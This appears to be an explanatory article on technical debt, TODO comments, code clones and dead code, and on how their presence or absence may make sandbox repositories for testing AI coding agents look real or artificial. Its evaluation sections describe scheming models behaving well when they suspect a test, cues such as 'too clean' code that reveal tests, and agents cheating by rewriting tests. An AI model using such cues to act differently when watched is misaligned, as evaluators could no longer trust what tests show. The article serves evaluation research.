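# Technical debt, code smells and TODO comments as signs of realistic code

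## What technical debt is and why it matters for test environments

Technical debt is a design or coding choice that saves effort now but makes later changes harder. Programmers use the term for the shortcuts, duplicated logic and temporary fixes that pile up in software over years of work under deadlines. Researchers have studied technical debt mostly to help teams manage it. It also matters to people who test AI coding agents in artificial code repositories, because traces of debt may help distinguish code with a real history from code written for a test.

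A short invented function shows the main kinds. It belongs to a billing program and turns an invoice into a PDF.

```python
def export_invoice(invoice, currency, legacy_mode=False):
    # FIXME: same loop as in export_credit_note(), move to a shared helper
    total = 0
    for line in invoice.lines:
        net = line.quantity * line.unit_price
        total += round(net * (1 + line.tax_rate), 2)

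    # tablepdf 2.3 loses the last row of every table, so give it
    # an empty one to lose. Remove when we move to 2.4.
    rows = list(invoice.lines)
    rows.append(EMPTY_LINE)

    return tablepdf.render(rows, total, currency)
```

The function prints every line of the invoice and the correct total, but it causes trouble when somebody has to change it.

The loop that adds up the total is a copy of one in the function that exports credit notes, so the two loops form a code clone, meaning a piece of code identical or very similar to another. If the tax rules change and the program must now round once per invoice instead of once per line, a developer has to make the same change in both loops. If the developer misses one, invoices and credit notes will disagree by a cent or two. The textbook *Object-Oriented Reengineering Patterns* likens copying to taking out a loan, since the programmer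 gets an almost finished piece of software at once but has extra work later.

The comment above the loop makes this self-admitted technical debt (SATD), debt that a developer acknowledges in writing, usually in a code comment marked TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. These markers are a convention and have no effect on the program. Developers also admit debt in issues, the entries in a project's list of tasks and faults. *Technical Debt Management in OSS Projects* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) collected 35,278 issues that developers on GitHub had labelled as technical debt, and treats them as a type of SATD.

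The function never reads its parameter `legacy_mode`, so any value a caller passes for it has no effect. This is a small case of dead code, which is code that never runs or whose result is never used. No developer has acknowledged the problem in a comment. Before deleting the parameter, a developer must search the program for callers that still pass it, because the deletion would break them.

The empty row is a workaround, meaning code that avoids a problem without solving it. The problem is often in a dependency, which is outside software that a program relies on, here the invented library `tablepdf`. When the team moves to version 2.4, every invoice will end in a blank row until somebody remembers to delete the extra line. In *Wait For It*, Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019) call such admitted debt "on-hold" because the developer is waiting for something else to happen first.

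A code smell is a pattern in working code that suggests it will be hard to understand or change, such as the copied loop or the unused parameter. Static analysis, the automatic inspection of source code without running it, can find both, but it would have little chance of recognising the empty row as a workaround without the comment. The terms also overlap, since the loop is a clone, a smell and self-admitted debt. Adding up separate counts of clones, smells and FIXME comments therefore doesn't give a project's total debt, because the same code can be counted more than once.

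### Where the terms come from

The debt metaphor goes back to the programmer Ward Cunningham. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) describes a program for managing short-term securities that a small team grew from a working prototype, rewriting its mature parts many times. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt", Cunningham wrote. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite, and every minute programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest.

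In a 2009 video about the debt metaphor, Cunningham favoured writing code that reflects the programmer's current understanding of a problem, even if that understanding is partial. As the team learned more, it would rework the program to look "as if we had known what we were doing all along", according to Kim and Wang's transcript of the video. Many readers had taken the metaphor to mean that a team may write bad code now and clean it up later, but Cunningham rejected that reading. *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor* (Jim Nielsen's Notes, 2020) quotes the video as saying "I'm never in favor of writing code poorly". Debt in this original sense is the difference between what a team knew when it wrote the code and what it knows now. Deliberately clumsy code is therefore a poor imitation of debt, because code with this kind of debt was a reasonable attempt when it was written.

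People have since come to use the term much more broadly. Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya (2012), in *Technical Debt*, complained that the metaphor had been stretched to cover almost any problem in software development. They themselves listed carelessness, lack of education and incompetence among the probable causes of poor internal quality, alongside the usual explanation, schedule pressure. They also pointed out that a choice can be right when a team makes it and become debt later because the technology around it changes.

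Kent Beck coined the term "code smell", and it became widely known through Fowler and Beck's *Bad Smells in Code* (1999), a chapter in a book on refactoring, which is the practice of restructuring code without changing what it does. Duplicated code came first on their list. They declined to say how many lines make a method too long, because they held that no set of metrics rivals "informed human intuition". Anyone who wants to count smells therefore has to choose a threshold without their guidance. C2 Wiki's *Code Smell*, a page from the programmers' forum where the term first circulated, describes a smell as a hint that something might be wrong and says the code may not need fixing at all.

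Fowler and Beck also noticed that programmers use comments as a "deodorant", and that code is often thickly commented because it is bad. In 2014 the researchers Potdar and Shihab used comments as data. Li and colleagues credit them with the concept of self-admitted technical debt, and *Examining the Impact of Self-Admitted Technical Debt on Software Quality* presents their work as a new way to identify debt. The developer has already judged the code, so the researcher only has to find that judgement in the comments, but the method misses debt that nobody wrote down, like `legacy_mode`.

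A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, produced an agreed definition of technical debt. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) defines it as design or coding choices that are "expedient in the short term" but may make later changes more expensive or impossible. It adds that technical debt affects only a system's internal qualities, chiefly how easily developers can maintain and extend the system. A second Dagstuhl group kept this definition nine years later in *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), which states that all software systems contain technical debt.

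### Debt and bugs

Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya's book *Managing Technical Debt* opens with a story that shows the difference between debt and a bug. In 1980 Philippe Kruchten was writing code at Alcatel for a device with 8 kilobytes of memory, and with the deadline close, the programmers mangled the code to make it fit. The next release had 16 kilobytes, but another deadline was near and nobody repaired the damage. When newcomers were appalled, their colleagues answered that the code "does the job and passes all the tests", and that anyone who wanted to fix it did so at their own risk. The book leaves defects out of its definition of technical debt because lumping the two together "muddies the water". In their 2012 article, the three distinguished them by visibility, since users can see a defect but only developers can see debt.

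Some researchers count bugs as technical debt. The literature review *Technical Debt Prioritization* (2019) reproduces a classification with a "defect debt" category, which covers bugs and failures, and Li and colleagues included "defect debt" among the labels they searched for on GitHub. Developers also write FIXME above code that gives wrong results as readily as above code that is merely ugly. Figures for admitted debt can therefore include some admitted bugs.

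The narrow definition is more useful for test environments. A planted bug changes what the program does, and therefore the agent's task, whereas planted debt should not change any test results.

According to *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026), technical debt is a problem only if somebody plans to change the affected part of the system. The Dagstuhl definitions separate the principal, which is what a better solution would cost now, from the interest, which is the extra cost of working with the code as it stands. The interest stops if nobody touches the code again. Interest is hard to measure, and *Using Analytics to Quantify the Interest of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Kamei, Maldonado and colleagues, 2016) found that few researchers had studied the cost of debt. Under a strict reading of the definition, a repository that exists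 only for an afternoon's test can hardly be in debt, even if it looks that way, because no team will ever maintain it. The exception is the agent under test, which does have to change the code and may have to make the same correction twice.

### Why evaluators care

A repository is the collection of files in which a team keeps a program, usually with a record of every change. A sandbox repository is one that evaluators set up as the working environment for an AI agent under test. The agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, much as it would for a paying user, while the evaluators watch for misconduct, such as rewriting a test that it cannot pass. The evaluators want to know how the agent would act in real work, and they can learn this from the sandbox only if the agent acts the same way in both places.

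Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably facing a test and not real work, threatens this. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) describes the worst case, in which a scheming model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and evaluators systematically underestimate the risk. The paper uses Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, builds a scenario around another and observes what it does. By default the auditor has to invent the instructions, tools and codebase, which often contain "tells that a capable model can detect". When the researchers gave the auditor real material to work from, including codebases, a judge model that had to pick out the test was much less likely to give "too clean" as its reason.

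The phrase "too clean" is the most direct link between technical debt and evaluation awareness, but the link is loose. The judge was reading whole transcripts, which contain user messages and tool output as well as code. "Too clean" might refer to missing TODO comments, or equally to a bug that turns up in the first file the agent opens.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The prevalence claim is that real code contains technical debt at rates researchers can measure. The detection claim is that a model uses the absence of debt as a sign that it is in a test. Much research on software maintenance bears on the prevalence claim, but it does not support the detection claim without several further steps.

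For a lack of technical debt to reveal a test to an agent, sandbox code would first have to contain less debt than production code. Avgeriou and Ozkaya's group warns against assuming that code from AI tools is free of debt, so this difference needs to be checked. The agent would then have to see the difference, and an agent that opens three files out of forty can't tell how much duplicated code is in the rest. It would also have to take tidy code as a sign of a test, although a new project or a careful maintainer would explain it just as well. Finally, the code would have to matter alongside the other cues. The judge in Kissane and colleagues' study also cited unrealistic user behaviour, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results, any of which could reveal a test even if the repository's debt were convincing.

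Recognizing a test also doesn't determine what a model will do. Kissane and colleagues found that their more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on its task. They call this result preliminary and say it could differ for other models and tasks.

The detection claim could also be true where the prevalence claim is false, because a model acts on its expectations of real code, which may be wrong. In the same study, the judge model sometimes confidently rated transcripts of genuine use as tests. If a model has learned an exaggerated picture of production code, it might judge a faithful copy to be fake. Only experiments on models can show whether that happens.

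### Amount and coherence

If the detection claim is true, an evaluator might use debt injection, which means deliberately adding technical debt to code that lacks it. The evaluator could aim to match the amount of debt in real code, measured by TODO comments per thousand lines, the share of duplicated code and the number of smells per file. Or the evaluator could aim for coherence, so that the comments, the code and the causes of the debt fit together.

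The amount of debt is the easier target, but it is less well defined than it looks. The 2025 Dagstuhl group holds that differences in context make it difficult, if not impossible, to compare debt across projects, so there is no single normal level to copy. Code analysers also detect only part of the debt, so an evaluator who matches their output has matched only that part. Kruchten and colleagues give the example of a team that should have prepared its program for translation into other languages two years ago, which no analyser will report.

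The 2016 Dagstuhl report offers a useful model for coherence, although it was meant for managing debt, not imitating it. Each item of debt has a cause, such as schedule pressure, the absence of a key person or missing information, and it has consequences. It sits in one or more concrete artifacts, mainly code but also tests and documentation. Applied to the invoice function, the model suggests several things an attentive reader could check. `export_credit_note()` should exist and contain the same loop. The project's dependency list should name `tablepdf` 2.3, not 2.4. There should be a reason for `legacy_mode` somewhere, perhaps an old caller that still passes it or an earlier version of the function that used it.

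A repository can have the right number of FIXME comments and still fail every one of these checks. A comment about time zones above a function that handles no dates adds to the count but makes the code less believable. It may even do more harm than no comment at all, since a workaround for a library the project doesn't use is harder to explain innocently than a tidy repository. Whether models run such checks is a separate question, but richer environments may be harder to keep consistent. In Kissane and colleagues' study, inconsistent tool results were the only complaint the judge made slightly more often once the auditor had real material, probably because the more complicated environment was harder to keep track of.

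## What developers admit in code comments

Researchers have counted self-admitted technical debt (SATD) in the comments of thousands of projects. An evaluator can use their figures to choose a believable number of TODO comments for a sandbox repository, but the figures range from about 1% to 31%. Although real projects do differ that much, much of the spread comes from how researchers search for the comments and what they divide the count by.

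### How researchers find the comments

A program can extract every comment from a codebase, since programming languages mark comments with fixed symbols, but deciding which comments admit technical debt is harder. In a 2014 study, Potdar and Shihab read 101,762 comments from four large open-source projects and listed more than 60 words and phrases that suggest such an admission, such as "ugly", "stupid", "at a loss" and "get rid of this". Other researchers could then search new projects for these phrases instead of reading every comment.

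The precision of such a search is the share of the comments it finds that really admit debt, and its recall is the share of all debt comments that it finds. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2019) report in *MAT* that the list had an average precision of 0.77 on eight projects but very low recall. No list of 60 phrases covers every way developers complain about their code, and the wording varies between projects.

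Guo and colleagues tried an even simpler method that looks for just four tags, TODO, FIXME, XXX and HACK, in upper or lower case. It also accepts a tag at the start or end of a longer word, to catch typing slips such as "pleasefixme". To check how well the tags identify debt, they randomly sampled a tenth of the debt comments and a tenth of the rest from ten Java projects whose comments other researchers had labelled by hand. Of the 277 debt comments, 219 contained a tag, as did 38 of the 3,420 others. On those counts, a tag search has a recall of 79% and a precision of 85%.

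That is impressive for such a crude method, although the data make it look a little better than it is. The researchers who prepared the comments had removed Javadoc, the formal descriptions that Java programmers put above classes and methods, unless it contained a tag, so the test excluded any untagged admissions there. Tag use also varies between projects. Tags appeared in 93 of the 96 debt comments sampled from the diagramming tool ArgoUML, but in only 5 of the 19 from the text editor jEdit.

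Maipradit and colleagues give examples of debt comments that a tag search would miss because they contain none of the four tags, such as "Workaround for JRUBY-4149" from the Ruby interpreter JRuby and "We know this fails - Bug# 1700093" from the database client SQuirreL. The search would also wrongly flag an invented comment such as "lock the account to slow down hackers", because "hackers" begins with "hack". In a to-do list program, it would flag comments about the product itself.

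The alternative is to classify comments by meaning, with a program that learns from hand-labelled examples. Such a program can find admissions that have no tag, but it also makes strange mistakes. Maipradit and colleagues worked from automatically labelled data in which "It is always a good idea to call this method when exiting an application" was classified as debt. Li, Soliman and Avgeriou (2022), in *Automatic Identification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt from Four Different Sources*, trained a neural network to find four types of debt in comments and other project records. The network's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.611. Researchers including Arcelli Fontana, Di Rocco and colleagues (2025), in *Binary and multi-class classification of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, have since used large language models for the same task.

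Careful studies finish by having people read the comments. Maipradit and colleagues discarded 19 of the 335 comments in their sample because they admitted no debt. Human readers agree fairly well on whether a comment admits debt but much less on what kind, so figures for each kind are less reliable than the total. In the same study, two researchers chose the same kind for only 45% of the comments before discussing their differences.

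### How common admitted debt is

Potdar and Shihab found admitted debt in 2.4% to 31% of files, depending on the project. Bavota and Russo repeated the study on 159 projects and found an average of 51 admissions per project. They used the same list of phrases, which misses many admissions, so 51 is probably an undercount. The ten hand-labelled projects in Guo and colleagues' data average 281 admissions each, but these are different projects, so the comparison is loose.

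In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Sridharan, Robredo and colleagues (2025) used a collection from far more projects, with 23 million comments from more than 9,000 open-source Java projects. A program labelled about 250,000 of the comments, or roughly 1.1%, as debt. The researchers calculated rates for 5,320 of the projects, with separate figures for header comments, which describe the class or method below them, and inline comments, which appear among the statements.

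| Measure | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Files with at least one admission | 2.4% to 31% | Potdar and Shihab, 4 projects |
| Admissions per project | 51 on average | Bavota and Russo, 159 projects |
| Share of all comments | 1.1% | Guo and colleagues, 10 projects |
| Share of comments after filtering | 7.6% | the same 10 projects |
| Admissions per 1,000 lines of code | 0.6 | the same 10 projects |
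| Share of inline comments | 1.9% to 7.0%, by project size | Sridharan and colleagues, 5,320 projects |
| Share of header comments | 0.5% to 2.5%, by project size | the same 5,320 projects |

Rates per file are much higher than rates per comment because one admission is enough to mark a whole file. If developers admit debt in a share *p* of comments, and the admissions are independent, a file with *n* comments has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of containing at least one. The same code can therefore have admissions in 1% of its comments and, at 20 comments per file, 18% of its files. Admissions probably cluster in troublesome files, which would lower the second figure. A project with long files will also look worse per file than one with short files, even if its developers admit debt equally often.

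The rate of admitted debt depends just as much on which comments are counted. The ten Java projects contain 259,229 comments, of which 2,812 admit debt. Before labelling them, the researchers removed licence notices, commented-out code, text generated by programming tools and most Javadoc, and merged neighbouring one-line comments. This left 37,056 comments and raised the rate from 1.1% to 7.6%. Filtering also changes the ranking of the projects. ArgoUML has the highest rate after filtering, at 17.9%, but its rate among all comments is 1.4%, below JRuby's 3.4%.

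The number of admissions per thousand lines is the most practical of these measures for somebody filling a sandbox. It ranges from about 0.3 to just over 1 in the ten projects. The line counts may include files in languages other than Java, in which case the density in the Java code is higher. At 0.6 per thousand lines, a repository of 5,000 lines would have about three admissions. One of 1,500 lines would have about one, though many real repositories of that size would have none.

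Small projects may exceed that average. Sridharan and colleagues found that debt made up 7.0% of inline comments in projects of up to 100,000 lines, but only 1.9% in projects of over a million. A few heavily annotated projects raise the 7.0% average, since the median small project had 3.1%.

Some real projects contain no TODO comments. For *What Makes a Good TODO Comment?* (2024), Wang, Gao and colleagues started with the 100 most popular Java repositories on GitHub and kept 53 after dropping tutorials and repositories without usable TODOs. They note that some projects do not accept code that contains TODOs.

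### Types of admitted debt

Most researchers use the five types that Maldonado and Shihab proposed in 2015.

- **Design debt** is poor structure, as in "FIXME: There's some code duplication here" from JRuby.
- **Requirement debt** is a feature that is missing or half finished. "TODO no methods yet for getClassname", from the build tool Apache Ant, is an example.
- **Defect debt** is a known fault that nobody has fixed, such as "TODO this causes errors on shutdown".
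- **Test debt** covers missing or poor tests. The shortest form is "TODO: test me".
- **Documentation debt** is missing or outdated explanation, as in "TODO (thomaswue): Document why this must not be called on floating nodes."

Design debt was the most common type in all five projects that Maldonado and Shihab studied, but its share ranged from 42% to 84%. Bavota and Russo split off "code debt" as a sixth type and put it at 30%, with defect and requirement debt at about 20% each. The results differ partly because a comment about a messy method can count as design debt under the first scheme and code debt under the second.

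Li and colleagues merged code and design debt for that reason, and left out defect debt. Besides code comments, their hand-labelled data cover issues, commit messages (which describe each recorded change) and pull requests (proposed changes that others review). The shares below are calculated from their counts.

| Type | Comments | Issues | Pull requests | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and design | 75% | 70% | 73% | 74% |
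| Requirement | 21% | 3% | 3% | 4% |
| Test | 2% | 11% | 10% | 8% |
| Documentation | 2% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Developers mention unfinished features mainly in comments, presumably because it is natural to note a missing function where the function should be. They rarely complain about tests or documentation there. A codebase in which a fifth of the TODOs were requests for more tests would be unusual by these figures.

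### Workarounds and waiting

Maipradit and colleagues sorted comments by what someone would have to do to clear the debt. They randomly sampled 335 of 2,507 commits in which developers had deleted a debt comment. The commits came from five Java projects, and about three quarters came from Apache Camel and Apache Tomcat. After removing comments that admitted no debt and commits that had only edited a comment, they had 286 comments left to classify.

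In 44% of these comments, the developer wanted functionality that did not exist yet, and in 17% the code needed restructuring. Another 15% were requests for clarification, such as "TODO: why not use millis instead of nano?" In 8% the developer openly described a temporary workaround, and in 5% the developer was waiting for something. Bugs accounted for 4% and explanations of awkward code for 2%.

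The workaround and waiting groups are small, at roughly 23 and 14 comments, and include only comments that developers eventually deleted. If developers remove workarounds more or less readily than vague wishes, the mix in existing code will be different. Each comment also received only one label, so a workaround that was waiting for an outside fix counted in only one group.

The researchers checked separately for "on-hold" comments, which state a condition that must be met before the fix. They found 27 among the 286, or 9%. Some of these had been placed in other categories. "TODO: Camel 2.9/3.0 consider moving to org.apache.camel" is a plan for restructuring that is on hold until a particular release. When they extended the search to 5,529 debt comments from 15 projects, they found 293 on hold, or 5.3%. Of these, 181 were in Camel and ArgoUML, and none were in the email program Columba.

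The conditions are often specific. A comment in the code-review tool Gerrit reads "TODO: remove this code when Guice fixes its issue 745" (Guice is a library that Gerrit uses). In Tomcat a developer wrote "TODO This can be fixed in Java 6", and in the database library Hibernate another wrote "FIXME Hacky workaround to JBCACHE-1202". Each comment refers to a version number or a bug report that a reader can look up. The sample also contains a vaguer comment, "TODO change to file when this is ready", in which the developer doesn't explain what "this" is.

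### How developers word their TODOs

To study how clearly developers write TODO comments, Wang and colleagues collected 2,863 of them from the change histories of 53 repositories. Two of the researchers read each comment along with the code change that introduced it. About 60% set out a task. The other 40%, which they call notices, state a problem, suggestion or question without specifying a task.

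A task counted as good only if a reader could tell what to do and how. A notice had to make clear what was happening and why it deserved attention. By this standard, 47% of all the TODOs were of low quality (57% of notices and 40% of tasks). These judgments are partly subjective, and ten experienced engineers who sorted a sample of 50 TODOs agreed with the researchers' labels about 76% of the time.

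Low-quality TODO comments are often very short, such as "TODO implement", "TODO remove this", "TODO fix me" and "TODO(b/159359614): enable", which includes a bug number but omits what to enable. The researchers also counted a bare link to an issue as low quality, since the issue may later move or disappear. Indecipherable notes, like "TODO ewwww" or "TODO ...", made up 18% of the low-quality comments in a closer analysis of 600 comments, which would be about 4% of all TODOs. Another 2% or so were stubs like "TODO Auto-generated method stub", which a programming tool inserts and the developer never deletes.

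Good TODO comments tend to give a reason or a condition for doing the work. One developer wrote "TODO(fry): enable this check once the default is changed to NULL_STATS_COUNTER" above some commented-out code. The text in brackets usually names a person, but some projects put a bug number there and many developers leave it out.

The analysis of 600 comments gives a second estimate of how common workarounds are. Requests to remove a workaround made up 20% of the good tasks and about 17% of the bad ones, which works out to about 11% of all TODOs. This is close to Maipradit and colleagues' 8%, even though Wang and colleagues sampled comments when developers added them rather than when developers deleted them.

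TODO quality varied widely between projects. Among the ten with the most TODOs, the share of good ones ranged from 38% in the testing library Mockito to 82% in the media player ExoPlayer. A sandbox could fall anywhere in that range and still resemble some real project. A set of TODOs that all name a clear task, give a reason and follow the same format would look odd, since even ExoPlayer's TODOs are not that consistent.

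### Where the comments stand

Debt comments appear mostly next to working code. In Sridharan and colleagues' data, an inline comment was about three to four times as likely to admit debt as a header comment, whatever the size of the project. This fits the idea that developers admit debt as they compromise on a particular line. It may also be because header comments describe a class to other programmers, which makes them an awkward place to admit debt.

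The researchers then looked at the statements immediately before and after each inline comment, and adjusted for how often developers comment there anyway. In projects of every size, admitted debt was most concentrated just before definitions, such as the start of a new method. The statement it most tended to follow varied with project size. This was exception handling (code that deals with errors while a program runs) in small projects, definitions in medium-sized ones and loops in the largest. There were only 41 projects in the largest group, so the result for loops could depend on the habits of a few teams.

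Without that adjustment, the most common position was between a branching statement such as `return` and a new definition, which usually means between the end of one method and the start of the next. It accounted for 9% to 11% of inline debt comments. In small and medium-sized projects, comments between two ordinary expressions and comments between two variable declarations came next, with 7% to 9% each. TODOs therefore have no single typical position.

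Sridharan and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that developers admit debt where they face uncertainty and trade-offs. That is plausible for exception handling, where a programmer often has to decide how to handle a failure that may never happen. But the researchers measured where the comments appear and did not ask developers why they wrote them. Their labels also come from a program and are subject to the errors typical of such programs.

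### Company code

Nearly all of these figures come from open-source software, mostly written in Java. Many sandboxes imitate a company's private code, which researchers can rarely examine. The best evidence on how open-source and private code differ is a 2021 study by Zampetti and colleagues, who interviewed ten developers and then surveyed 52 from industry and 49 from open-source projects.

Company and open-source developers described very similar habits in how they annotate debt and what they typically write. In companies, however, guidelines may prescribe how developers should record debt, and fear of blame discourages them from admitting it, whereas open-source developers freely admit the need for improvements.

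These are answers to questions rather than counts of comments, so nobody can derive a rate for company code from them. They do suggest that the wording in open-source projects is a reasonable model for a company sandbox, but how many comments to include is less certain. If fear of blame keeps developers quiet, company code could contain fewer admissions for the same amount of debt, and a sandbox with a few TODOs would be as believable as one full of them. A firm with strict guidelines might also have more uniform comments than Wang and colleagues found, perhaps with a ticket number in each.

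### Issues and commit messages

Comments were the most popular place to admit debt among the developers surveyed by Zampetti and colleagues, followed by commit messages, pull requests and issues. In data that Li and colleagues labelled by hand, debt was mentioned in about 14% of 5,000 commit messages, 14% of 5,000 pull-request sections and 13% of some 23,000 issue sections, compared with 6% of 62,000 filtered comments. A section is a title, a description or a single reply. Some of these texts report debt that the developer has just fixed, so not all of them admit to a remaining problem in the code.

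Developers describe technical debt in different words depending on where they are writing. Tags such as TODO are typical of code comments, and Li and colleagues found that comments share the fewest debt-related keywords with the other sources. Issues and pull requests have the most similar vocabulary, probably because both are conversations.

Much of the technical debt that developers record in issues seems to go unmentioned in code comments. In *Beyond the Code*, Xavier, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) studied 286 closed issues that developers had labelled as technical debt, most of them from Microsoft's code editor VS Code and the development platform GitLab. They found the pull request that resolved the issue in 167 cases and ran an automatic detector on the lines it deleted. The detector found a debt comment in 48 of these cases (29%).

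The true overlap may be even smaller. One comment the detector flagged is an invitation to "create a pull request against the original repository", which isn't an admission of debt. But the detector could also have missed untagged admissions, and it didn't process comments that developers forgot to delete when they fixed the problem. Even allowing generously for such errors, much of the debt these teams discussed couldn't be found by reading only the source files. A sandbox with TODO comments but no issues and only one commit in its history lacks the other places where real developers admit debt.

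## Duplicated and dead code in production systems

Developers don't mention much of their technical debt in comments, but tools can find two common kinds, duplicated code and dead code, by analyzing the source. Surveys usually find that 5% to 20% of a system's code is duplicated, and in one group of Java programs the median share of dead methods was 12%. Both figures depend heavily on what the detector counts as duplicated or dead.

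### Four types of clone

Researchers commonly sort clones into the four types that Roy and Cordy describe in *A Survey on Software Clone Detection Research* (2007). The invented example below starts with a loop that adds up an invoice, followed by clones of that loop.

```python
# Original
total = 0
for line in invoice.lines:
    total += line.quantity * line.unit_price

# Type 1
total = 0    # before tax
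for line in invoice.lines:

    total += line.quantity*line.unit_price

# Type 2
weight = 0
for item in parcel.items:
    weight += item.count * item.unit_weight

# Type 3
total = 0
for line in invoice.lines:
    if line.cancelled:
        continue
    total += line.quantity * line.unit_price

# Type 4
total = sum(line.quantity * line.unit_price for line in invoice.lines)
```

A Type 1 clone differs from the original only in layout and comments. In a Type 2 clone, names, data types and fixed values may also differ, as when a loop for invoices is copied and adapted for parcels. In a Type 3 clone, somebody has also added, removed or changed statements. A Type 4 clone does the same computation with different syntax, and its author may never have seen the original. Not everyone uses this scheme, and the *State of the Art Report on Clone Detection* lists three well-known reviews that have three,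 four and nine types.

### How detectors find clones

A token-based detector first splits code into tokens, the smallest meaningful units, such as a name, a number or a bracket. To catch Type 2 clones, it can then replace every name and number with a placeholder. The invoice loop and the parcel loop both turn into this sequence:

```
NAME = NUMBER for NAME in NAME . NAME : NAME += NAME . NAME * NAME . NAME
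```

The detector reports any repeated sequence of at least a minimum length. An added statement splits the sequence, so the detector can miss a Type 3 clone if neither part reaches that length.

*SourcererCC* (2015), by Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, presents a detector that avoids this problem by ignoring token order and comparing how often each token occurs in two blocks of code. If only words and numbers count, the invoice loop has 12 tokens and the Type 3 version has the same 12 plus four more, so 75% of the longer version matches. The parcel loop shares only `0`, `for` and `in` with the original, or 25%. Comparing token counts therefore works well when a developer has added a line, but less well when they have changed every name.

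A syntax-tree detector parses the code into a tree that represents its structure. It then searches for similar subtrees (Mahajan and Ashima, 2014, *Software Cloning in Extreme Programming Environment*). In the invoice example, the `for` loop is a node with one branch for the list of lines and another for the addition, which contains the multiplication. Layout doesn't affect the matches, because the tree has no spaces or line breaks. Each match is also a complete unit, such as a loop or a function, whereas a token match can begin halfway through one function and end in the next. However, the detector needs a parser for every programming language. Neither method is likely to match the original loop with the one-line `sum`, and Roy and Cordy consider Type 4 clones the hardest to detect.

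Whether a detector reports a clone depends as much on the minimum length it requires as on its method. Counting punctuation, the invoice loop has 19 tokens on three lines. Roy and Cordy cite 30 tokens as a reasonable minimum for the token-based detector CCFinder, and other researchers have required 6, 15 or 50 lines. With any of these settings, a detector would miss the loop even if a program contained ten exact copies of it. People also disagree about what counts as a clone. In one experiment, three experts disagreed about more than 60% of the clones that detectors had reported.

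### Duplication rates

Roy and Cordy's range of 5% to 20% for duplicated code covers results from several research groups. The results of Baker, Baxter, Kapser and Godfrey, Laguë, and Mayrand show how much definitions of duplication differ.

| Researchers | Duplicated share | What counted as a clone |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | 13% to 20% of large systems | Matches of at least 15 lines, without comments |
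| Baxter and colleagues | 12.7% of one system | Similar syntax trees |
| Kapser and Godfrey | 10% to 15% of large systems | Matches of at least 30 tokens |
| Laguë and colleagues | 6.4% to 7.5% | Whole functions only |
| Mayrand and colleagues | 5% to 20% of industrial code (an estimate) | Functions with similar metrics |

Some systems are far above this range. Mahajan and Ashima cite up to 38% from Baker and 59.3% from Ducasse and colleagues. Roy and Cordy put the Ducasse result at about 50% and say the system was written in COBOL, an old business language. They also list COBOL among the languages that lack parameter passing, a way to reuse one piece of code with different values. Programmers who can't reuse code this way have to repeat it, which may explain part of the duplication.

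Other teams duplicate very little code. Mahajan and Ashima reproduce a comparison of nine codebases, six of them from teams that fully or partly followed Extreme Programming, which calls for constant restructuring of code. Those six had between 0 and 5 exact clones each, while the other three had 2, 5 and 19. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a sandbox repository with few clones could pass for the work of a disciplined team. All these studies are older than AI coding tools, so they describe code that people wrote.

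### Copies within a file, across files and across repositories

A reader is most likely to notice copies in the same file. In Java's standard library, for example, the methods `getSoLinger` and `getSoTimeout` read different settings of a network connection. Their bodies have the same structure and differ mainly in the name of the setting and the value they return if it is missing. Only `getSoTimeout` has the keyword `synchronized`, which makes the pair a Type 3 clone.

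Duplicated code is harder to notice when the copies are in different files. An agent that corrects one copy will find the other only if it searches for it or happens to open the file that contains it. So a sandbox can have a realistic overall rate of duplication even though the agent never sees any duplicates, or a low rate that looks high to the agent because both copies are in the file it has to edit.

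Rates of copying between repositories are much higher. *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) compared files from 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are openly declared copies of whole projects. The projects held 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, but only 85 million were distinct. Depending on the language, between 9% and 31% of the projects shared at least 80% of their files with other projects.

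Most of this duplication comes from JavaScript, where only 6% of the files were distinct, compared with 60% in Java. JavaScript also supplied 262 million of the files, according to the slides for Lopes's talk *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*. A blog summary of the study, also titled *DéjàVu* (2017), attributes JavaScript's duplication mainly to `node_modules`, the folder where a package manager puts copies of the outside libraries a project uses. Only 6% of JavaScript projects had uploaded this folder to GitHub, but it accounted for almost 70% of the files.

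These figures can't be compared with Roy and Cordy's range, because a project may consist entirely of files that also exist elsewhere and still have no two similar functions. The similarity threshold affects the results here too. *Detecting code duplications in the NPM community*, a study of published JavaScript packages, found that 17.1% of files resembled a file in another package, but it counted files as similar if they scored 0.5 or higher.

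### Why developers copy code

Developers often duplicate code because of deadlines, since copying a working solution is faster than designing a general one. Roy and Cordy also mention programmers who don't know a field well enough to write their own solution, and managers who measure productivity in lines of code. Sometimes the code belongs to another department, and a developer who isn't allowed to change it has to copy it. Other clones arise without copying. Anyone who adds a button with Java's Swing toolkit has to create it, put it in a container and attach the code that responds to clicks, so these passages look similar across programs.

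Duplicating code can also be a sensible decision. Linux device drivers contain a lot of duplication because they share an interface and mostly follow similar logic. A developer who copies the driver for a related device expects the two to diverge as the hardware changes. In safety-critical systems, separate teams may deliberately create Type 4 clones by writing the same function independently, so that one mistake is less likely to disable both versions.

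The case for duplicating code is clearest in financial software. Roy and Cordy report that an error there can cost millions in a day and that testing takes 70% of the effort. A developer who copies code that has already passed its tests needs to test only the changes. Developers may not want to fix a bug in every copy, because other code may depend on the faulty behaviour. Kapser and Godfrey identified eight patterns of cloning and judged some of them beneficial.

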